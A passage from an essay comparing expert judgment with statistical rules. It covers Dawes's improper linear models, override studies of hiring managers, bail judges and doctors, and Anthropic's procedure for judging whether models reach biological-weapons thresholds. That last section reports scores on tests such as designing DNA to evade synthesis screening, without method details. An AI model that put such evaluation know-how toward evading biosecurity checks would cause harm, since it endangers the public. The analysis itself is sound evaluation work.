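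Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* gives the results for five tasks. An "improper" model takes its weights from something other than a fit to the outcomes, such as a judge's habits, a random draw or a decision to make them all equal. The figures are correlations with the outcome.

| Task | Average judge | Copy of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
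|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, judged by psychologists | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| First-year grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of an ellipse, judged by laboratory subjects | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not given |

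Random weights were about as good as the judges' own weights in the first two tasks, better in the next two and worse in the last. So there is little sign that the judges knew anything useful about how much each cue should count, beyond which way it pointed. Equal weights beat the copies in all five tasks. (The admissions committee's figure is shaky, because only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings.)

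Equal weights even beat the fitted weights in the three tasks about students. Dawes says a fitted formula needs 15 or 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights on new cases. The grade-prediction tasks had 90 students and ten cues, or nine students per cue. The fitted weights were clearly best in the first task, which had 861 patients.

Nearly any set of weights will do because different weighted sums rank cases in much the same order. Suppose two people each add up two cues on the same scale, *X* and *Y*, but one doubles *X* first and the other doubles *Y*. If the cues are uncorrelated, the two totals correlate at 0.80. If the cues correlate at 0.50, as test scores often do, the totals correlate at 0.93.

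Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculates how much accuracy is lost by weighting all cues equally. Suppose there are *k* unrelated cues, the best weight for each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.5 is used for all of them. Wainer puts the expected loss at *k*/96 of the variation in outcomes. The correct figure is *k*/48, because the average squared error in each weight is 1/48, but the loss is still small. With three cues, the best weights would explain about 81% of the variation and equal weights about 75%.

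Equal weights also beat random ones because an equally weighted sum is the average of all the random sums, and averaging cancels their individual errors. The average of the psychologists' judgments beat the typical psychologist for the same reason.

Choosing the wrong cues reduces a rule's accuracy far more than choosing the wrong weights. Suppose two unrelated cues each correlate 0.50 with the outcome, so that their plain sum correlates 0.71 with it. Doubling one cue by mistake lowers that correlation only to 0.67, but leaving one out lowers it to 0.50, and counting one in the wrong direction lowers it to zero. Dawes and Corrigan concluded that the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Dawes thought people are good at choosing the variables but bad at adding them up. The rule's advantage therefore depends on experts first choosing the cues and deciding whether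 each one raises or lowers the prediction.

A rule may need very little to predict well. One formula for marital happiness subtracts the rate of fighting from the rate of lovemaking. In a study of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples fought more often than they made love, while only two of the 30 happy couples did. In a second study, with 27 couples, the formula correlated 0.40 with ratings of happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor alone.

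This tolerance for crude weights has conditions:

- **Direction.** A higher score on each cue must point the same way whatever the other cues are. Body temperature fails this test as a sign of illness, since both high and low readings are bad, but distance from normal temperature passes. The relationship doesn't have to be a straight line. The experimenters in the ellipse task computed the values by multiplying pairs of cues and adding the products, and a plain sum still reached 0.97.
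- **Correlation.** The cues should not pull against each other. If *X* and *Y* correlate at −0.50, the two totals in the earlier example correlate at only 0.50, and the choice of weights starts to matter a great deal.
- **Scale.** The cues need a common scale before anyone adds them up.

Unaided judgment often goes wrong when cues are on different scales. Dawes asks how to compare an applicant who has an admission test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Plausible applicants score between 500 and 800 on the test and have averages between 3.0 and 4.0. The first applicant therefore leads by about a quarter of the test range and the second by two fifths of the grade range, so equal weights favor the second. Few people do that calculation in their heads, and it gets harder with more cues. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, matching averaged 0.88 in tasks with two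 or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more.

Equal weights can be used without a record of outcomes, as they would be in an equally weighted score for AI models. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet that would stop attackers better, and civil liberties groups objected that it caused worse injuries. Each side hired ballistics experts and argued for a particular bullet. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers which effects mattered, and had the experts rate every bullet on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet with the best score stopped attackers better than the one then in use and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it. The weights probably mattered less than the ratings because,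 as Dawes notes, all but eight of the bullets were plainly worse than some other bullet, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight.

### Feedback

Experts could in principle learn better weights from experience, but many seldom find out whether they were right. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) write in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* that a physician's patients may not come back or may go to another doctor, and that managers often can't tell whether the feedback they get is accurate. Dawes and colleagues ask how many clinical psychologists look up their clients years later and compare the outcomes with their written predictions.

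Experts usually see outcomes for only a skewed sample of cases. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978. The board granted parole in 85% of 743 cases, and it followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. Nobody could observe how the other 15% would have behaved if released. Among the prisoners who were released, the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to success over the next year, with no correlation above 0.06. A formula using three facts from the files (type of offense, number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak but better. The interviewers' ratings might have looked better if everyone had been released, because they had already screened out the prisoners who worried them most. But that screening also kept them from learning whether their worries were justified.

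Predictions can also change the outcomes that are supposed to test them. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects certain diners to tip badly, gives them less attention, and so gets a small tip. Conversely, if staff on a psychiatric ward expect a patient to be violent and take precautions that work, their correct warning looks like a false alarm.

Memory also distorts feedback, because people recall the striking case in which a hunch beat the statistical rule. Dawes suggests that clinicians keep a written record of their predictions so that the failures are just as easy to find. Hindsight distorts feedback too. When a parolee commits a new crime, anyone can find reasons for it in the file, and this feels like understanding. Few people then look up the parolees with the same reasons in their files who stayed out of trouble. Much of this argument rests on examples, so poor feedback is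 a less firmly established cause than inconsistency or bad weights.

Even prompt and honest feedback might not be enough. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that people improved more when they learned the outcome after each judgment. Information about the task itself did help, such as how strongly each cue was related to the outcome. This fits with Goldberg's finding that judges did not catch up with the simple rule through practice. When luck has a large influence on outcomes, a single result is very weak evidence about whether the weights were right. Someone has to tally hundreds of results to find out, and fitting a formula is a way to do that.

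### Recht's proof

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to applying group statistics to individuals. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent is either certain to offend again or certain not to, and anyone who knew all the causes could say which. Recht quotes the passage, then uses a standard argument from decision theory to show why a forecaster who doesn't know all the causes should still use the 80% figure.

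The argument compares forecasters on *N* cases. In each case, a forecaster sees some data *x* and makes a prediction *p*. The outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A scoring rule *S*(*p*, *y*), agreed on in advance, sets the penalty for each prediction, and the forecaster with the lowest average penalty wins.

Next, cases with the same data must get the same prediction. This makes it possible to sort the cases into groups with identical data. Let *n*ₓ be the number of cases in a group, *p*ₓ the prediction for that group and *q*ₓ the share of the group in which the outcome happened. The average penalty is then the sum, over all groups, of

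(*n*ₓ/*N*) × [*q*ₓ *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)].

Each bracket contains only one group's prediction, so the forecaster can minimize each bracket separately. The only information a bracket contains about the people in its group is their outcome rate *q*ₓ, so the best prediction for the group depends only on that rate and the scoring rule.

Under squared error the penalty is (*p* − *y*)², and the bracket simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when the prediction equals the outcome rate. For Allport's delinquents, predicting 0.8 for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Predicting 1 for everyone gives a penalty of 0 for the 80% who reoffend and 1 for the others, which averages 0.20. A forecaster who accepts Allport's view, and declares 80% of the group certain to reoffend and 20%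 certain not to without being able to tell who belongs in which group, has the highest average penalty of the three, 0.32.

Under the same formula, inconsistency worsens a forecaster's score. A forecaster who randomly says 0.6 half the time and 1.0 the other half averages the correct 0.8 but scores 0.20, no better than someone who always says 1.0.

The scoring rule can count some mistakes as worse than others. If missing a reoffender is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to treat a group as dangerous once its reoffending rate passes 1 in 11. Scoring by averages can therefore still account for rare disasters, but people must decide beforehand how bad a disaster would be compared with a false alarm, and know the rate well enough to tell whether it is above the threshold.

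Knowing the rate is the hard part. The proof uses rates that a scorer could calculate only after seeing every outcome. A real forecaster has to estimate them from past cases, and Recht warns that such rates often go out of date. Medical risk scores may stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. The forecaster also needs enough past cases in each group. Five yes-or-no cues make 32 groups, which is manageable, but 20 cues make more than a million, most of which will be empty. Practical rules therefore rely on shortcuts such as weighted sums, and the proof does not guarantee that a particular shortcut comes close to the true rates.

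Another assumption is that the expert sees only the data *x*. An expert who knows more can distinguish between cases that get the same prediction from the rule. If a counselor could tell which of Allport's delinquents would stop offending, the counselor's penalty would be zero.

Recht calls the result "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of score already fixes the best procedure. The term describes the contest well, but it doesn't make Meehl's finding trivial. The proof limits how accurate any rule or person can be with the same data. A veteran who had learned the right rates and applied them consistently would tie with the best rule, and researchers had to study people to discover that few do this. The proof also doesn't predict that experts with extra information would so often fail to beat the rules, or that random weights would do about as well as the experts' own.

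It also doesn't support a rule written without a record of outcomes, because there are no rates to put into the formula. The case for such a rule has to rest on its consistency and on its writer having chosen the right cues and correctly judged whether each should raise or lower the score.

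## When do experts match or beat a rule?

An expert can beat even a good rule by knowing something the rule leaves out. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, so a rule based on that record gives Glotz a 90% chance of going this Friday. An observer who knows that Glotz has just broken a leg will put the chance near zero, and will almost certainly be right. A formula for moviegoing is unlikely to include broken legs, because they are so rare that the record may not contain one.

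Meehl accepted that clinicians could spot such cases, but still wanted to count how often they were right. In a passage that Recht quotes, a clinician insists that a patient differs from those in the statistical table. Meehl's answer is to check how the clinician's predictions turned out the other times he felt that way. If those predictions were less accurate than the table's, the feeling is no reason to depart from the table.

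A broken leg is also an unusually good reason to overrule a formula. Anyone can check that the leg is broken, and its effect on plans for an evening out is obvious without data. Most reasons for an exception are weaker, such as a sense that an applicant is keener than the test score suggests.

### The arithmetic of overrides

An expert overrides a rule by setting aside its conclusion in a particular case. Suppose a rule is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an expert reverses its conclusion in 20 of the 100. If the rule was wrong in 8 of those 20, the expert corrects 8 mistakes and makes 12 new ones, so the number of correct conclusions falls from 80 to 76.

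This expert did better than chance, catching eight of the rule's mistakes in 20 reversals, whereas reversing 20 cases at random would catch only about four. But on a yes-or-no question, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which is hard to achieve when the rule is right four times out of five. It gets harder as the rule gets better. A rule that is right in 95 of 100 cases makes only five mistakes, so an expert who reverses more than ten cases is certain to lower accuracy.

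Experts might do better if they overrode the rule less often. If the expert in the example had reversed only the five most obvious cases and been right about four of them, accuracy would have risen to 83. Real clinicians don't seem to be this selective. Dawes, Faust and Meehl wrote in 1989, "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries, an online collection of research notes). Clinicians were more accurate overall when they stuck to the formula.

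Requiring experts to be right more than half the time when they overrule a rule assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of reoffenders, overruling a verdict of "safe" is worthwhile if the expert is right more than 1 time in 11, while overruling a verdict of "dangerous" is worthwhile only if the expert is right more than 10 times in 11. An expert may also overrule a rule just because its cut-off seems too strict or too lax. That is a disagreement about how bad each mistake is, not about the prediction, and changing the cut-off for all cases would be more consistent than making exceptions case by case.

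### Hiring managers and bail judges

Economists can now use large sets of records to check overrides in ordinary work. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. The company that sold the test had compared applicants' answers with their later performance, so the rule was actuarial. The rule rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

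The main outcome was how long people stayed in the job, which matters to these firms because they pay for weeks of training and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Workers stayed about 25% longer once a site had introduced the test, so the ratings were useful, but managers often overruled them. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

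Managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. We would expect the opposite if managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. In data on 445 managers and 91,000 hires, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than a colleague's at the same site hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. Testing also helped less at sites with more exceptions.

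The firms didn't run an experiment, so other explanations are possible. The records don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have made an exception. But the pattern was the same when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. They also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed 14% longer, and passed-over yellows 12% longer, than the reds whom the manager had hired first. Passed-over greens stayed 4% longer than yellows, though that estimate is imprecise. In the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions brought no clear gain, so managers didn't seem to be choosing faster workers at the expense of longer stays.

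The workers did simple tasks alone, and managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so managers had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues think a manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

Bail judges make more serious decisions, and a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could substantially outperform judges working alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined whether judges who see an algorithm's advice can improve on it. They studied a large mid-Atlantic city where the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. A points system based on facts such as age and criminal record gives each defendant a risk score and recommends release or detention.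 Judges overruled 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

Researchers can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, just as they couldn't for the prisoners refused parole in Pennsylvania. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by using the fact that defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release nearly everyone with a given risk score, so the researchers used those judges' cases to extrapolate to the release of the whole group. They then compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm, but was stricter or more lenient, would therefore get the same results.

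The judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. But the other 10% beat the algorithm. These estimates depend heavily on extrapolating to detained defendants. With only best- and worst-case assumptions about those defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. However, the researchers got similar results with several ways of extrapolating and several definitions of misconduct.

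The better judges differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. The better judges had no more experience than the weaker ones, and they overruled the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar records.

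Angelova and colleagues also built formulas that imitated the judges' decisions, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than their formulas, as had most of Goldberg's psychologists. The better judges beat theirs, which is good evidence that they noticed something relevant that the formulas missed. A court could therefore gain by letting only its best judges overrule the algorithm, but it would have to identify them by scoring judges' past overrides, because seniority doesn't predict which judges are best.

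Judges consider more than accuracy when deciding whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 50% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who frees someone on an algorithm's advice takes less of the blame if that person then commits a violent crime. If so, experts sometimes follow or override a rule more to protect their reputations than because of what they believe.

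### Doctors and guidelines

Evidence on overrides in medicine is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Abaluck and co-authors of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and many doctors did no better than chance. Finkelstein and co-authors found in 2022 that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do. They may know when a guideline doesn't fit, but the finding doesn't establish that departing from it makes them healthier. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and co-authors, radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions were no more accurate on average unless they also received information about the patient's context.

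Doctors usually know things about a patient that a guideline ignores, and this extra knowledge would never make a perfectly rational doctor's decisions worse. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, show that it guarantees little once doctors can make mistakes. Suppose treatment A would work for 60% of patients and treatment B for 50%. A guideline that prescribes A for everyone succeeds with 60%. If doctors choose for each patient instead, their success rate could be anything from 10% to 100%.

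The two extremes come from the same possible population, in which 10% of patients would respond to both treatments and everyone else to exactly one. Doctors would cure everyone if they always picked the right treatment, but only the 10% who respond to both if they always picked the wrong one. Deciding whether doctors should be free to choose therefore requires measuring how well they choose, not just how well each treatment works.

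### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Some experts make remarkably good judgments. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had spent much of his studying its successes, tried to work out which experts do. They agree that skilled intuition is the recognition of familiar patterns. It requires an environment regular enough to contain valid cues, and the expert must have had a real chance to learn those cues through long practice with good feedback.

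Firefighting meets both conditions. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, and an experienced commander has seen many fires. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can recognize some dangerous infections before the blood tests come back positive. A stock's price, by contrast, already reflects any public information that could predict its changes, so a trader has no valid cues to learn. Long-range political forecasting fails for a similar reason. The experts the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better at it than newspaper readers.

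A 1992 review by James Shanteau fits this account. He found expertise among astronomers, test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff. In the studies of bail and hiring, court judges and people who select staff also did badly when they overrode the rule. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and not at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein think that such uneven expertise is normal, so an expert's good record on one task is only weak evidence that they will do well on another.

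Kahneman and Klein also give a more serious example of a self-fulfilling prediction than the waiter's small tip. An early 20th-century physician often had hunches about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing hands between patients. This spread the disease to those patients, and their infections seemed to confirm the hunches.

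Experts can't reliably judge their own skill by how confident they feel. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but his certainty didn't fade. Confidence tends to depend on how consistent the evidence is, and weak evidence can be very consistent when it repeats the same information. This weakens the case for letting experts overrule a rule only when they feel sure.

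Kahneman and Klein give conditions under which an expert will be better than a novice, but they acknowledge that an experienced clinician can beat novices and still lose to a simple formula. The stable cues and prompt feedback that help an expert learn also make it easier to collect data and fit a formula. So the expert keeps a clear advantage over the formula only if the cues are hard to record or there is no time to record them. Both are true for the fire commander, but a bail judge reads a printed report, where the cues are already recorded.

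### Theories, open questions and changing populations

An expert with a well-confirmed causal theory can make predictions without a record of similar cases. Engineers could use the laws of motion to calculate a spacecraft's path to Jupiter before anyone had sent one there. Dawes, Faust and Meehl acknowledged in 1989 that such predictions succeed when the expert knows the main causes, can measure them accurately and has a well-tested theory that links them to the outcome. They suggested that the few medical studies that slightly favored doctors tended to involve judgments of this kind. Most theories in the social sciences met none of these conditions.

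The broken leg is a smaller example of this, because everyone has a sound theory of how it affects walking. But having a theory doesn't justify relying on intuition. The engineers calculate the path with equations, which give the same answer whoever uses them. In Meehl's terms, their method is mechanical but not actuarial. Experts are needed to supply the theory and judge whether it applies.

Experts are also hard to replace when nobody can list the possible answers beforehand. A formula can estimate whether a building will collapse within ten minutes, but it can't come up with a plan for getting people out. Klein and colleagues expected fire commanders to choose between two options, but found that they usually thought of only one. The commanders imagined carrying it out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and considered another option only if they couldn't fix the problem. There was no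 fixed set of choices for a formula to score. Recht warns against forcing every decision into a short list of outcomes so that a statistical rule can handle it, because whatever doesn't fit the list is then ignored.

Experts may also have an advantage when the population changes and an actuarial rule goes out of date. Recht notes that data scientists at technology companies call this staleness and constantly retrain their systems to keep up. The bail agency in Angelova's study had updated its algorithm several times to reflect more recent defendants, but it stopped using the latest version in early 2020, when the pandemic ended in-person interviews.

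An expert can sometimes see that a rule is out of date before there are enough outcomes to prove it. A doctor who learns of an effective new treatment knows that the old survival tables underestimate survival, even if no patient has yet been cured. This is a broken-leg case that applies to every patient, so it calls for suspending or refitting the rule rather than making separate exceptions. But experts' experience also goes out of date. A doctor who trained before the new treatment arrived may still expect patients to die at the old rate. Experts have an advantage after a change only when they understand what has changed and roughly how much it matters. Recht points out that the clinician and the statistician are equally stuck if new cases have nothing in common with old ones.

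### Testing whether an expert adds anything

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose a test of whether an expert knows something that a rule leaves out. They group together cases that an algorithm can't tell apart, then check whether the expert's opinion still predicts the outcome within each group. If it does, the expert must be using information that the algorithm doesn't use. Comparing the expert's overall accuracy with the algorithm's wouldn't reveal this.

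Alur and colleagues tried this on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, combines nine facts about the patient into a measure of risk. The researchers first took a random 80% of the data and grouped patients who were identical on all nine facts. No algorithm limited to those facts could distinguish between patients in the same group. The doctors' decisions seemed to predict who would suffer serious complications, but most of the 669 groups contained only a handful of patients. With so many tiny groups, some strong correlations will appear by luck.

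Grouping patients by their total score gave fewer, larger groups. Doctors' decisions still predicted complications at most levels of the score, including just above and just below the recommended cut-off for admission. But that result concerns only one formula, and a better one using the same nine facts might have captured whatever the doctors saw.

The full method is a compromise between the two groupings. The researcher chooses a set *F* of formulas that someone could realistically use. A group *S* of cases then counts as indistinguishable if, for every formula *f* in the set,

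|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S*)| ≤ *α*.

Here *X* is the recorded data, *Y* is the outcome and *α* is a small number. The covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The condition means that within the group, no formula in the set is more than negligibly related to the outcome. For the emergency patients, Alur and colleagues used every decision tree with at most three questions in a row. This sorted more than 5,000 distinct combinations of patient characteristics into seven groups, and the doctors' decisions added information that no such tree could supply.

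It doesn't follow that the doctors should have the last word. Suppose that 100 patients have identical scores and 20 of them will have complications. A doctor admits 50, of whom 16 have complications, and sends home 50, of whom 4 do. The doctor's opinion is clearly valuable, because it splits a group with a uniform 20% risk into one half at 32% and another at 8%. But as a prediction of who will have complications, the doctor's decision is right about only 16 + 46 = 62 patients. A rule that predicts no complications for anyone is right about 80. (The doctor may still be right to admit so many, if a missed bleed is much worse than a wasted bed.)

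Alur and colleagues therefore add the doctor's opinion to the prediction only for groups where it helps. They found that the standard scores were highly competitive with the doctors overall, even though the doctors had information that the scores lacked. Their method depends on which formulas the researcher includes, and an expert who passes the test may just be combining the recorded facts in a more complicated way. The test also needs a record of outcomes, and a doctor's decision can affect which outcomes get recorded.

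### Observers and final judges

Experts can act as observers, who collect evidence, or as final judges, who combine it. Einhorn's pathologists were useful as observers but nearly useless as final judges. Most of the advantages that experts have over rules come from observation, and a formula can often use what they observe.

The neonatal nurses, for example, couldn't at first explain how they recognized an infection. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and compiled a list of warning signs. Some had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers confirmed the list with nurses at another hospital and used it to train newcomers. A hospital could also have used the list to make a scoring sheet.

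The bail study supports the same conclusion. The city's judges generally decided before the hearing, from a printed report, so most of the information the better judges used was already on paper. In about 10% of cases, an officer had noted an aggravating factor that the algorithm didn't count, usually a threat to other people. These factors predicted misconduct well, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight. Adding them to the algorithm might have captured some of the better judges' advantage, whichever judge was on duty.

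Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, apply this division of labor to evaluating AI systems that answer questions about the news. Several of them work for Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations. Senior experts explain how they judge sample answers, and the company turns their reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to rate more answers. An AI model then learns to reproduce the ratings, and ordinary code adds them up. On political neutrality, the experts agreed with one another fairly well, at 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against the experts' consensus.

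Those figures measure agreement with experts, not whether the experts are right. Copying a group's judgments also copies any mistake the whole group makes. Goldfarb and colleagues cite Kahneman and Klein's conditions to support their approach and suggest that intelligence analysis may meet them. But Shanteau lists intelligence analysts among the professions whose experienced members performed poorly.

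Any formula will omit some observations because nobody foresaw them, so experts must be able to overrule it in those cases. Meehl's demand suggests how to allow this without inviting too many exceptions. The expert records the override and the reason for it before the outcome is known, and someone later counts how often each expert and each kind of reason was right. A reason that is repeatedly right can then go into the formula.

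## How do AI developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

AI developers set cut-offs for many of their tests, but people weigh the results and make the final decision. Anthropic describes this process in its system cards, and its 2026 decisions about chemical and biological weapons show when it relies on judgment rather than fixed rules.

### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic tests several versions of each model, including a "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, lists evidence from automated tests, uplift trials, red-teaming by outside experts and assessments by other organizations. The company's specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible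 Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

The policy defines each threshold in words. For example, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of "one of a small number of world-leading specialists". The definition includes no test score, and the card has no formula for deciding from scores whether a model has reached the threshold.

An earlier version of the policy required new tests after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in getting the most out of a model. In August 2025 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so the policy required no new tests, though the company ran some anyway. According to *Section 2* of a set of online notes on Claude Mythos Preview, the policy began to put less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more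 on overall risk in February 2026. Anthropic must now publish a new analysis if a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed, which is a matter of judgment.

| Step | What Anthropic does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a model needs a new analysis | Applied numerical triggers in 2025; now asks whether the model is "significantly more capable" | Mechanical in 2025, clinical now |
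| Flag a score on an automated test | Compares the score with a preset cut-off | Mechanical |
| Rate the model's help in red-teaming | Experts choose a number from 0 to 4 using written descriptions | Clinical, recorded on a fixed scale |
| Decide whether the model has reached a threshold | Specialists write an analysis and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides | Clinical |
| Handle doubt about CB-1 | Treats the model as having reached it | Mechanical, once somebody judges that there is doubt |
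| Choose safeguards | Applies a standard set for CB-1 and adds others case by case | Partly mechanical, partly clinical |

Anthropic takes its cut-offs from human scores, other software or round numbers. It has no record of what people managed to do with models that scored above or below those cut-offs, so none of these steps is actuarial.

### What the cut-offs do

Anthropic uses three kinds of automated test for CB-1, the ability to help people with basic training make known weapons. Two long virology tasks ask a model to plan how to acquire a pathogen, and a score above 0.80 counts as notable. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first and 0.91 on the second. The older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 on the first task and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82, so a strict reading of the cut-off would make the newer model look less dangerous. Anthropic looked at the answers, found that Mythos 5's were shorter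 and often skipped small steps that earn points, and concluded that the model's ability had not really declined. Meehl worried about this kind of override, but this one was probably sound because anyone with the answers could check the reason for it.

The second test consists of multiple-choice virology questions with images, and its cut-off is the experts' average score of 0.221. Mythos 5 scored 0.56. The cut-off no longer separates recent models from one another, though the test isn't strictly saturated because no model is close to a perfect score. The same has happened to one of the CB-2 tests, in which a model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly. Its cut-off is the accuracy of a publicly available protein model, and every Claude model tested since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten it.

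The third CB-1 test has the opposite problem. It asks a model to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks at DNA-synthesis firms, and even the "low concern" level requires success with all ten pathogens on the list. Mythos 5 succeeded with two, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, with one. Two of the five scoring criteria are saturated, since all the models earned full marks on them. In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it plans to drop the test because a good score may not mean the design would work biologically.

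The definition of "high concern" on this test also changed between the two cards. In June, a model reached that level if it evaded every screening method for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet every criterion for all ten pathogens with every method, which is far harder. A cut-off loses much of its advantage over case-by-case judgment if it changes from one model to the next.

In the most demanding automated test for CB-2, a model receives measurements of some RNA sequences and must predict the scores of others and design better ones. Anthropic's partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had given the task to 57 people from the top of the job market in this field. Mythos 5's average beat the 75th percentile of these people, the first of two marks that Anthropic had set. The second is the best human score.

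Anthropic calls these CB-2 tests "necessary but insufficient" signs of the ability to design new biological sequences. Once every new model passes them, they add little to the decision, which then depends on exercises with people.

### The CB-2 decisions of 2026

The strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in crop protection. Six biologists with PhDs were each paired with an expert in using AI models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat every team with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working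 days without AI.

If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by luck one time in five, and less often if specialists still had an edge. The result is some evidence that the gap had closed, but six teams are too few to tell by how much. Every team also had the model, so the exercise doesn't show that the generalists would have lost without it. In a repeat with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists scored marginally higher, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

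Anthropic decided in June that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, mainly because of two weaknesses:

- **Ideas.** The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new, and its designs were often too complicated.
- **Strategic judgment.** It carried out plans despite having noticed flaws in them, gave optimistic timelines and overlooked how errors build up over a long project.

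Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and raise their chances of success, but could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise. It said replacing such expertise "may now be possible in a few areas". It had no laboratory evidence on whether the model's biological designs would work.

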